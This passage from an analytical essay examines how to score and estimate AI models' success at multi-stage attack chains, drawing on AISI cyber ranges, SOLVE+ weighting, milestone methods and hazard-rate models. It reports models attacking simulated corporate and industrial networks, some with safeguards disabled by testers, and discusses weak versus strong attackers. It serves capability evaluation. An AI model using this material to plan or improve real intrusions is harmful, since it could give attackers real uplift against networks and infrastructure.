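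Which ranking is right depends on the purpose. An attacker who can easily retry would prefer System B, which has about an 83 percent chance of finishing at least once in five tries. An attacker working with a skilled intruder might prefer System A, which almost always gets well into the network and leaves the rest to a person. The share of runs still going at each step shows where each system fails. All of System A's runs end at steps 8 to 10, in the middle of one stage, while six of System B's ten runs end at step 5, the first step after the handoff from purchasing.

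Scores also depend on how testers combine attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's average success rate as 27 percent, presumably because one success is enough for a scenario to count as solved. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI publishes both step counts and completions for some of its tests, so the two can be compared on real systems. One of these tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed 22 steps on average and finished the chain in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude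 Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, about two thirds of the way, combines three finished attempts with seven unfinished ones that averaged just under 18. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 in total, and the three finished attempts account for 96 of those, leaving 124 for the other seven. The unfinished attempts therefore got only about two steps further on average than Opus 4.6's average attempt, and most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead came from the three that finished.

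A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, AISI's 7-step industrial attack, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

Completion counts from ten attempts can vary a lot by chance. If nine completions were spread at random across two sets of ten attempts, a split at least as uneven as six and three would occur more than a third of the time. The change from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence by itself that Mythos Preview improved, though the improvement may well be real, especially since the newer checkpoint also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete. The reported count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also changed, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among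 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in AISI's later post.

Step counts use more of the information in each run, but they depend on the budget. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the models it tested kept completing more steps as they used more tokens. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a note in 2026 on scores that depend on budget. If a score levels off early, one figure at a reasonable budget is enough. If it keeps rising, testers need to report either how it grows with spending or how much it costs to reach a fixed score. AISI shows the growth by plotting the average number of steps completed against tokens used.

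The results also have limits that no scoring rule can remove. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. The model starts from this prepared access, so the test omits the handoff that would normally come before the intrusion. The ranges also have no active defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. This particularly affects partial scores, because a noisy step earns full credit even though it could end the attack in a defended network.

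The Last Ones has little room left to measure improvement in the strongest models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, covering AISI's results from July 2026, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation. AISI has since built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models in its title, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved a range with stronger security controls in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none.

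Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12. Completion rate therefore can't distinguish these two models, just as it couldn't distinguish models that never finished. They still differ in the median cost of a success, which is METR's measure of the cost of reaching a fixed score. It was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

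Zero Energy is still very different from a defended company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the range's network is much smaller and simpler than most real ones and that no people or AI systems respond to the attack.

### Credit for easy steps

Giving equal credit for every step assumes that the steps are equally hard, which is rarely true. In the July tests, the openly available model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. That is a third of the steps, but it could be more or less than a third of the difficulty, depending on how hard the remaining steps are, which a step count doesn't measure.

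Giving every milestone equal credit can also overvalue easy steps. ExploitBench, which Yan describes, tests how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw in part of a web browser. It has five milestones, from reaching the faulty lines of code to running the attacker's own instructions. Yan calls the lowest one mostly an exercise in reading the patch, which the model receives at the start. With equal credit, that milestone would be worth a fifth of the score. Mythos Preview reached the top milestone on 18 of the 41 flaws, and no publicly available model in the test reached it on any.

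Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, provide a clear case of partial credit reversing an order. RoboLab is a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks for robots. Each task consists of subtasks, and each subtask consists of events such as grasping an object and dropping it in the right place. The score is the weighted average of the subtask scores, with equal weights unless testers change them, and a finished attempt always scores 1. The best robot policy, π0.5, gave these results:

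| Tasks | Attempts completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 29.7% | 0.39 |
| Complex | 13.5% | 0.44 |

The policy completed 29.7% of simple tasks and only 13.5% of complex ones, yet its average score was higher on complex tasks (0.44, compared with 0.39). This is probably because complex tasks usually have more subtasks, so a robot can earn credit for completing one before it fails. Since finished attempts score exactly 1, unfinished attempts averaged about 0.35 on complex tasks ((0.44 − 0.135) / 0.865) and about 0.13 on simple tasks ((0.39 − 0.297) / 0.703).

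Yang and colleagues take the 0.44 to mean that the policy reached nearly half the milestones even though it seldom finished, and that such policies often fail in the final stages. The policy did reach nearly half the milestones on average across all attempts, but the failed attempts reached only about a third. That average could come from some attempts failing near the end and many failing near the beginning, so it doesn't establish that failures often happen in the final stages. The number of attempts still going after each subtask would show where they failed.

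Partial scores can still show differences between policies that completion rates miss. Three of the five policies completed none of the complex tasks, and their partial scores were 0.12, 0.09 and 0.09. The difference is small, but the first policy may be ahead. Comparing scores across tasks of different lengths can be misleading, and so can treating a high score as a high chance of finishing. In SkillHorizon's finance tasks, partial scores and completion rates differed widely.

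### Weighting steps by difficulty

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a method for rating the difficulty of simulated cyberattacks, which testers could use to decide how much each step should count. The designers of a scenario rate it before they test any AI system on it. They consider six capabilities:

- vulnerability research, which means finding flaws in code
- exploit development, which means turning flaws into working attacks
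- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- operational security, which mostly means avoiding detection
- social engineering, or deceiving people
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which means holding a long operation together across many tools and kinds of work

Irregular divides these into 21 narrower skills, with written guidelines for what each score means. Scores normally run from 0 to 10 and reflect how hard the work is for people. A newcomer to security research can usually handle work scored below 4, and work scored 9 or higher requires top specialists.

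The designers score the first five capabilities separately at each step. They then combine the scores c1 to c5 with a natural logarithm:

step score = ln(e^c1 + e^c2 + ... + e^c5 − 4)

Each extra point multiplies the difficulty, so the formula converts the scores back into multiples, adds them up, subtracts 4 so that a step with five zeros scores zero, and converts the result to the original scale. The result stays close to the highest capability score. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2 overall, and one with two scores of 3.0 scores 3.7.

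The same operation combines the step scores s1 to sn into a score for the scenario. Orchestration enters only here, as a single score for the entire operation:

SOLVE+ = orchestration / 5 + ln(e^s1 + e^s2 + ... + e^sn − (n − 1))

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario that MITRE built from public reports on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The scenario scores 5.4 in total. Its orchestration score of 4.2 contributes 4.2 / 5 = 0.84 points, and the ten steps contribute the remaining 4.56.

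Each step's contribution is easier to see if the logarithm is rewritten as ln(1 + the sum of (e^s − 1) over all steps), where a step scored zero adds nothing to the sum. Since e^4.56 is about 95.6, the sum over the ten steps must be about 94.6. Irregular gives the scores of three steps, so subtracting their terms leaves the combined contribution of the other seven.

| Part of the scenario | Score | e^s − 1 | Share of the steps' total |
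|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7, collection and exfiltration | 3.0 | 19.1 | 20% |
| Step 8, lateral movement | 3.4 | 29.0 | 31% |
| Step 9, further collection | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1% |
| The other seven steps together | | 45.3 | 48% |

The other seven would each score about 2.0 if they were equally hard. Irregular designed SOLVE+ to rate scenarios, but testers could also use the shares in the last column as weights for partial credit. Completing step 9 would then add about 1 percent to an attempt's score, compared with 10 percent if all steps earned equal credit.

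These weights would largely solve the problem of how finely testers divide the chain into steps. Adding ten trivial steps with a score of zero changes nothing, and neither does splitting a step scored 3.0 into two, provided the scorers give each half about 2.35. If they carelessly gave both halves 3.0, the step would count double, so the solution depends on their judgement. Irregular has a second person review the scores before it uses a scenario.

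Difficulty for people may also be a poor guide to difficulty for AI systems. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. Irregular chose the human scale because difficulty for models is a less established concept. It suggests that the score can also serve as an estimate of uplift, because a model that completes a step rated at expert level gives its user expert-level ability. But this assumes that the user can use the model's output, which is often the hard part at a handoff.

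### One number for integration

Orchestration is the part of SOLVE+ closest to the integration steps of an attack chain. It covers the plan, the dependencies between phases, and the range of tools and domains. Because SOLVE+ is a logarithmic score, adding points for orchestration amounts to multiplying the difficulty of the steps. In the APT29 scenario, the multiplier is e^0.84, or about 2.3. This resembles splitting full completion into one factor for the stages and another for the handoffs.

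Testers can score the handoff factor separately for each handoff, but orchestration is a single judgement about the whole scenario. Irregular's step-by-step profile shows it as the same constant under every step. One very bad handoff could produce the same score as several slightly awkward ones, and the profile has no entry for recording that an AI system has improved at a particular handoff.

Dividing the orchestration score by 5 also limits how much integration can matter. The highest possible orchestration score, 10, adds 2 points, which multiplies the difficulty by about 7.4. A chain of four easy stages, each scoring 2.0, scores about 3.3 before orchestration is added and at most 5.3 afterward, which is in the middle of the medium band. The chain would therefore rate as medium even if one of the handoffs were practically impossible. Irregular describes the divisor as its current best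 estimate, based on its own data. It also considered putting orchestration inside the logarithm with the other capabilities, which would give the APT29 scenario a score of about 5.1 instead of 5.4.

Irregular leaves physical work out of SOLVE+ on the grounds that AI systems currently can't do it, though it accepts that such work can be critical to an operation. It also leaves out general skills such as ordinary software engineering, to keep the framework specific to hacking. Those choices are sensible for rating a network intrusion, but in the four-stage chain every handoff has at least one side that is partly or wholly outside the framework, since it involves the money, the equipment or the machinery. A tester could use SOLVE+ to weight the steps within the intrusion, but would need another way to compare the intrusion with the purchase.

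### Steps that nobody observed

Better weights don't help with steps that an attempt never reached. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview didn't complete the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary computer systems. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A partial-chain score would give it no credit for the industrial steps, the same as if it had tried them and failed. Weeks later, a newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader who had taken the earlier score as evidence of weak industrial skills would have had little reason to expect this.

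It can be just as hard to say why an attempt stopped where it did. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers the GLM-5.2 results, notes that a record of steps doesn't show whether a model lacked the skill for the next one or lost its ability to plan over a long attack. In the first case, a person with the missing skill could get the model past that step, but in the second, the model would need help from then on.

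Testers can investigate both questions by starting new runs beyond the block, from a correct input. Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, used an early form of this idea in its subtask mode. According to Yan, the model in unguided mode received only the final goal and up to 15 rounds of action. In subtask mode, the testers broke each puzzle into a series of questions, such as which file contained the flaw, and allowed five rounds for each.

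Among the models first tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided result, solving 17.5 percent of the puzzles. In subtask mode, o1-preview did best, completing 46.8 percent of the subtasks. Cybench reports that models failed to combine pieces of information they already had, but the gap between the two scores is not a reliable measure of that difficulty, because they come from different models and count different things. The subtask questions also gave away much of the plan, since a model asked which file contains the flaw learns that a file contains one. A fair comparison would use the same model and count whole puzzles in both modes.

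Cybench can measure little further progress. According to Irregular, the strongest models now solve practically all of it. Its design is still useful for longer chains, as long as testers report guided and unguided results separately.

### Routes that skip steps

Attackers may not follow the route that a list of steps describes. In Zero Energy, the designers intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a fault in the range's router let them reach protected internal services without doing so. Scored against a fixed list, a successful run would be missing the first steps. Counting those steps as failures would penalise a model for finding a shorter route, but counting them as successes would credit it with work it didn't do. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should separate the ability to get in from the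 ability to use the access.

Zero Energy also had no deliberately planted route to the goal. Its designers could check whether a model had gained administrative control of the research systems, but they couldn't list in advance every step that would lead there. Yang and colleagues report a related limit in robotics. Their subtask scores don't work for open-ended instructions such as cleaning up all the laundry, so a person has to judge the result.

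Scoring results instead of steps avoids much of this. MHBench, another benchmark in Yan's survey, consists of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. It measures whether a model captured at least one critical asset, how many of its trials did so, and what share of all the assets it captured across its trials. None of these measures depends on the route the model took. The last one pools the trials, so it depends on how many there are. Five trials that each captured a different fifth of the assets would score 100 percent, even though no single trial captured more than 20 percent.

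For a chain that crosses several domains, the equivalent is to place milestones at the handoffs and define them by what the next stage needs. "Funds that the supplier will accept" is a better milestone than "stolen currency converted into ordinary money", because the North Korean officials who paid in stablecoins would have met the first without doing the second. Where possible, someone from the receiving side should judge whether a milestone has been met. An expert in industrial control can tell whether the files from an intrusion are complete enough to work with, which the intruder usually can't. Testers can then report how many attempts were still viable at each handoff, and use those counts to help estimate the chance of full completion when no attempt reaches the end.

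## Estimating the chance of completing the whole chain from its parts

A conjunctive estimate of the chance of completing the whole chain combines the probabilities of all the stages that must succeed. Testers need one when complete attempts are too rare or too expensive to count. It relies on the chain rule of probability, which the four-stage calculation also uses.

The rule requires each rate after the first to be conditional on success at all earlier stages. Rates from separate tests of each stage don't meet that requirement, so multiplying them can give a figure that is much too high or much too low.

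### Errors in both directions

The simple product comes out too high when handoffs lose quality, as in the four-stage example, where it gives 0.216 instead of 0.062.

Hu and colleagues tested their humanoid robot on other chains besides the one through the doorway, some with a physical robot in a real room. Multiplying their single-task rates gives the predictions below.

| Chain | Setting | Product of single-task rates | Measured success |
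|---|---|---|---|
| Crouch, then sit | Simulation | 80% | 73% |
| Crouch, walk to a box, push it | Simulation | 87% | 64% |
| Go through a door, then walk to an object | Real | 86% | 100% |
| Crouch, then sit | Real | 85% | 60% |
| Crouch, walk to a box, push it | Real | 81% | 50% |

Four of the five chains succeeded less often than the product of their parts' success rates would predict. The exception is weak evidence because each real-world chain had only ten trials. A chain with a true success rate of 86 percent would succeed in all ten about a fifth of the time. In the longest real-world chain, three of the five failures came after the robot ended its crouch with its head turned away from the box.

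Multiplying the average success rates of the stages underestimates the chance of completing the chain when the same attackers tend to do well at every stage. Suppose 2,000 attackers attempt a three-stage chain and no attempts fail at the handoffs. Half of the attackers succeed at each stage 90 percent of the time, and the other half succeed 10 percent of the time.

| | Skilled attackers left | Unskilled attackers left | Total | Chained rate |
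|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
| After stage 1 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| After stage 2 | 810 | 10 | 820 | 0.82 |
| After stage 3 | 729 | 1 | 730 | 0.89 |

Of the 2,000 attackers, 730 complete all three stages, a rate of 0.365. That is almost three times the estimate from testing each stage separately on all 2,000, which would give an average success rate of 0.5 per stage and a product of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Each attacker's skill stays the same, but the unskilled ones drop out early, so the skilled ones make nearly all of the later attempts. The error grows quickly with the length of the chain. Over ten stages, the product of averages is about 0.001 and the true rate is about 0.17.

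Testers can avoid this error by multiplying each attacker's success rates across the stages before averaging across attackers. In this example, the attackers' chances of completing the chain are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.1³ = 0.001, which average 0.365. This method requires the same attackers to attempt every stage, but tests of separate domains usually recruit different people for each. The same error arises with a single AI system if some targets are easier than others at every stage.

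Outside computer security, a committee of the US National Academies listed the same problem, probabilistic dependency, among its concerns about a risk assessment for the NBAF, an American animal-disease laboratory. That assessment mostly used a 0.005 chance of human error per opportunity. If errors were independent, two would coincide once in 40,000 cases, but a tired or badly trained worker could make both far more often.

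The two errors can also offset each other. If each of the two handoffs in the three-stage example had a ratio of 0.6 for every attacker, full completion would fall from 0.365 to 0.131. The simple product of 0.125 would then be almost right, even though it ignores both the handoffs and the differences between attackers. A close match between the product and the measured completion rate is therefore poor evidence that the stages are independent.

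### Repeated attempts and alternative routes

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With the 6.2 percent chance from the four-stage example, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.938^10, or about 47 percent. A low chance per attempt can therefore mean nearly even odds for an attacker who keeps trying. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes models of nine cyber risk scenarios, keeps the number of attempts per attacker separate from the probability that an attempt succeeds.

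The 47 percent figure depends heavily on attempts being independent. If 6.2 percent of attackers always finished and the rest never did, the success rate of a single attempt would be the same, but ten attempts would be no better than one. The mixture of skilled and unskilled attackers lies between these extremes. Treating ten attempts at 0.365 as independent gives a 99 percent chance of finishing at least once. The true share of attackers who do so is about 50 percent, because nearly all the skilled ones succeed and almost none of the unskilled ones do.

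Repeated runs of AI agents are not independent in this sense either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR data in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. An agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has already failed a task is therefore less likely to succeed on the next attempt than its average score suggests.

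Attackers can sometimes retry a failed stage without starting again from the beginning. In the four-stage example, three independent tries at the intrusion would raise its chained rate from 0.24 to 0.56 (1 − 0.76³) and full completion from 6.2 to about 14.5 percent. But if the first try failed because the attacker bought the wrong equipment, the second and third would probably fail for the same reason. A defender who noticed the first try might also make the others harder. Testers would have to measure the success rate of second tries separately, starting from the situation the first try left.

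Alternative routes similarly raise the chance of completion, but only for the part of the chain where they differ. Suppose the attacker can buy from either of two suppliers, each with a success rate of 0.54. If the two outcomes are independent, the purchase succeeds with probability 1 − 0.46², or 0.79, and full completion rises from 6.2 to 9.1 percent. Counting the suppliers as two separate chains would give 1 − 0.938², or 12 percent, which is too high because both routes depend on the same fundraising, intrusion and physical attack. The second supplier adds even less if both use the same bank, because the bank could block either payment.

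### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some writers distrust long products of guessed probabilities altogether. The online reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts their standard example, a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and 0.5^6 is a little under 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 percent. Silver's estimates for the last two stages implied at most 25 percent.

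According to the entry, a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, but the probabilities for the last two stages should have assumed that Trump had already got through the first four. A candidate who can do that is probably much stronger than he first looked. The same effect raises the chained rates in the table of skilled and unskilled attackers. Even forecasters who know to use conditional probabilities may not update enough, because imagining a success is less persuasive than seeing one.

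A stage on the list may also turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. And people tend to avoid probabilities close to 1. If an analyst divides a stage with a true success rate of 0.8 into five equally likely steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 0.956 for the product to be right. If the analyst is reluctant to go above 0.85 and gives each step that value, the estimate for the stage falls to 44 percent. A sceptic can therefore make almost any outcome look unlikely by adding steps. The entry quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommends against using it at all.

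Giving up on products goes too far, because the chain rule is a theorem, and a long product of correct conditional probabilities is correct. Errors come from the numbers and the list of stages, and analysts can check both. Avoiding products wouldn't prevent the misuse of arithmetic either, since someone can make almost any outcome look likely by listing many alternative routes and giving each a modest chance.

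The objection is also much weaker against measured rates than against guesses. A tester who counts how many of the attempts that pass the purchase stage also pass the intrusion stage doesn't have to imagine what the surviving attempts are like. Splitting the intrusion into more steps doesn't change the result, because the measured rates still multiply to the same share of survivors. Measurement doesn't correct for including unnecessary stages, though, and the whole objection applies to a risk model that gets its probabilities from experts. These mistakes are dangerous in a safety assessment because most of them make an attack look less likely than it is.

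A direct estimate of the whole chain is a useful check on the product of the stage probabilities. If an expert puts full completion at 10 percent but gives stage probabilities that multiply to 1 percent, at least one of the answers is wrong, and asking why may reveal a missed dependency or route.

### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model around the differences between attackers. They wanted to know whether a deliberate biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or from the few actors with a lot. In their risk chain, an actor who intends harm must pass N steps. The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's power and follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near one for strong actors. The steps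 are independent for any given actor. If they are equally hard and an actor of power x passes each one with probability p(x), then

P(actor of power x completes the chain) = p(x)^N

Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones. The expected number of completions at each level of power is the number of actors at that level multiplied by p(x)^N.

This invented example illustrates the model with two kinds of actor. There are 10,000 weak actors, who pass each step 10 percent of the time, and 10 strong actors, who pass each step 90 percent of the time. Each actor tries once.

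| Steps in the chain | Expected completions by weak actors | Expected completions by strong actors | Share due to weak actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |

With six steps, strong actors carry out almost every completed attack, even though weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. Each step removed multiplies the weak actors' completions by ten and the strong actors' by only about 1.1, so the weak actors soon overtake. *Who Should We Fear More* similarly finds that the perpetrator of an attack would probably be powerful, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

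Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. In a reply, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argued that for the most destructive biological attacks, one step is massively harder than the rest and only highly resourced actors could pass it. If so, making the other steps easier would do little for weak actors. Montague offers this as a theoretical argument for use in the absence of empirical data, so it shows how much the conclusion depends on the relative difficulty of the steps but doesn't establish that difficulty.

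The model's conclusions also depend on what counts as a step. An integration step that can fail should count, because an attacker has to get past it. Leaving out the handoffs makes the chain look shorter than it is and weak actors look more dangerous. An AI system that reliably handled the handoffs would effectively shorten the chain, and weak actors would benefit most. The model assumes that steps are independent, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a weak actor completes one step so badly that the next becomes harder.

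### The milestone method

Testers of AI agents face a practical version of the same problem when an agent almost never finishes a task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around it in 2024, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, described and tested later that year. The milestone method works as follows:

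1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must complete in a fixed order.
2. Run the agent from the beginning many times and record the share of runs that pass the first milestone.
3. Start new runs as though the agent had already passed the first milestone, and record the share that pass the second. Repeat this for every later milestone.
4. Multiply the shares.

Testers can choose the starting point in the third step. Phuong and colleagues used a "golden" solution, a correct set of earlier results written by a person, while Højmark and colleagues drew at random from the agent's own successful runs. The product of the success rates includes losses at the handoffs when steps start from the agent's own results (chained success rates), but not when they start from a golden solution (isolated success rates).

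The method's advantage is lower variance, so the estimate changes less from one set of runs to the next. In a complete run, an agent that fails early provides no information about the later milestones. Højmark and colleagues proved that N runs per milestone give a variance no higher than N complete runs do, provided the milestones are necessary.

In the four-stage example, 100 attempts at the whole chain estimate the 6.2 percent completion rate with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The milestone method, which runs each stage 100 times from stored outputs, reduces that to about 1.4 points. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage because most attempts at the whole chain stop early, so 100 of them involve only about 233 stage runs, compared with 400 for the milestone method. If every stage takes the same resources to run, testers could use the resources for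 those 233 runs to run each stage 58 times. The standard error would then be about 1.8 points, still a clear improvement over 2.4.

The drawback is bias, an error that more runs do not remove. The method counts only completions that pass every milestone in the prescribed order, so the estimate is too low if an agent can finish by another route.

Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The tasks involved running programs and solving problems in logic and mathematics, and each subtask depended on the result of the one before. The agents used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo for some easier ones. For each task, the researchers made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone, and they graded the complete runs in two ways:

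| What counted as success in a complete run | Tasks whose true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval |
|---|---|
| Every milestone correct and in order, and a correct final answer | 1 of 10 |
| A correct final answer | 7 of 10 |

The multiplication therefore worked well when its assumptions held, but it consistently underestimated success when only the final answer mattered, as it usually would to an attacker. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that favour the method, and they expect the bias to be worse in complex work, where there are more ways to reach the goal. The bias comes from the fixed list of milestones, so a stronger agent than GPT-4o, which is long out of date, could make it worse by finding more shortcuts. A milestone estimate would have missed the completions in AISI's Zero Energy range that skipped the intended first steps.

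It is hard to predict whether the estimate for an attack chain will be too high or too low. Golden starting points raise it by leaving out handoff losses, while fixed milestones lower it by leaving out alternative routes. Testers can largely remove the upward error by starting from the agent's own outputs, and can reduce the downward error by defining each milestone by what the next stage needs.

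### Expert best-of-N

If no run passes a particular milestone, the product is zero and doesn't show how close the agent came. Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N for such cases. At each step, the testers generate N possible continuations and rank them from most to least probable under the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The agent continues from there, and the testers record the position i of the chosen continuation.

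A choice further down the list means that the expert contributed more. The method expresses that contribution as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of information and converts the total back into a probability:

P(success) ≈ 1 / (i1(i1 + 1)) × 1 / (i2(i2 + 1)) × ... × 1 / (ik(ik + 1))

where i1 to ik are the positions chosen at the k steps. If the expert picks the first continuation, then the third, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7 percent.

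Even the best possible choice at a step halves the estimate. Suppose a task has ten steps so easy that almost any continuation would work. The expert picks the first continuation every time, and the method estimates a 1/2^10, or about 0.1 percent, chance of success, although the agent would nearly always complete the task.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the weights. The method resembles importance sampling, a statistical technique that makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The correct weight is the probability of an outcome in the original process divided by its probability in the altered one. For an easy step this is close to 1, but expert best-of-N can never use a weight above 1/2. An expert who marked every useful continuation, instead of stopping at the first, would provide a much better estimate of the agent's own chance of progress, but would have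 to read more.

In tests on the same set of tasks, the estimates had little correlation with the agents' true success rates and were consistently too low. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the method is unreliable for safety decisions. Unlike the milestone method, it works on tasks with no natural milestones and can bring out behaviour that an agent rarely shows. But an expert has to read several continuations at every step, which is slow and expensive.

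They recommended that future work borrow methods from the study of rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which researchers have used to simulate how proteins bind. With AI agents, this would mean running many attempts at once, copying those that make progress and discarding some that don't, while adjusting how much each remaining attempt counts. An attempt that took an unexpected route could stay in the sample and count if it finished, which would address the main cause of bias in the milestone method.

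### Half-lives for AI agents

Later work tried to predict an agent's success from the length of the task alone. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software, research engineering and cybersecurity. He measured the length of a task by how long it takes a human. His proposal was that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, if it hasn't failed already, is always the same. Success then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope:

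P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t / h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula is the product rule with a very large number of small, equally risky steps. It implies that the longest task an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. A 99 percent success rate would require tasks about one-seventieth as long as the half-life.

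Under this model, dividing up the work doesn't change the chance of success, so one 60-minute task has the same chance as six consecutive 10-minute tasks. This is convenient for estimating long tasks, but it assumes that handoffs cause no loss. An attack chain across four domains would get the same estimate as a programming task of equal length. A better version would give each domain its own half-life and multiply the result by the handoff ratios, but testers would have to measure all of those. Unlike a real attack, METR's tasks also involve no other agents and few limits on resources.

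In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. A more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, had given a better account of METR's data. With h still standing for the length at which success is 50 percent, it can be written as

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The fitted values were significantly below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The formula gives these success rates:

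| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of h | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times h | 6% | 20% | 31% |

For a long attack chain, the choice of curve could therefore change the estimate by a factor of three or more. It is unclear from the data which curve to use. Ord reported that METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, but their estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

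Zhao then showed in November 2026 that such curves cannot establish whether the hazard falls within a task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Agents rarely finish the risky ones if they are long, so most successes at long lengths come from the safer ones. The combined curve therefore flattens, as if the hazard were falling within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. The same effect makes the product of averages too low when attackers differ in skill.

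Zhao tells the two explanations apart by running each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as a single run of a two-hour task with the same hazard, since each requires two hours without a failure. The single long run would be more likely to succeed than the pair if the hazard fell as a task went on, and less likely if it rose.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five frontier models that Zhao could check this way. Among tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, they did so for none of the ten frontier models. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that requiring four successes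 out of four shortens the task that agents can manage by a factor of about 2.4, whereas a constant hazard would predict a factor of 4.

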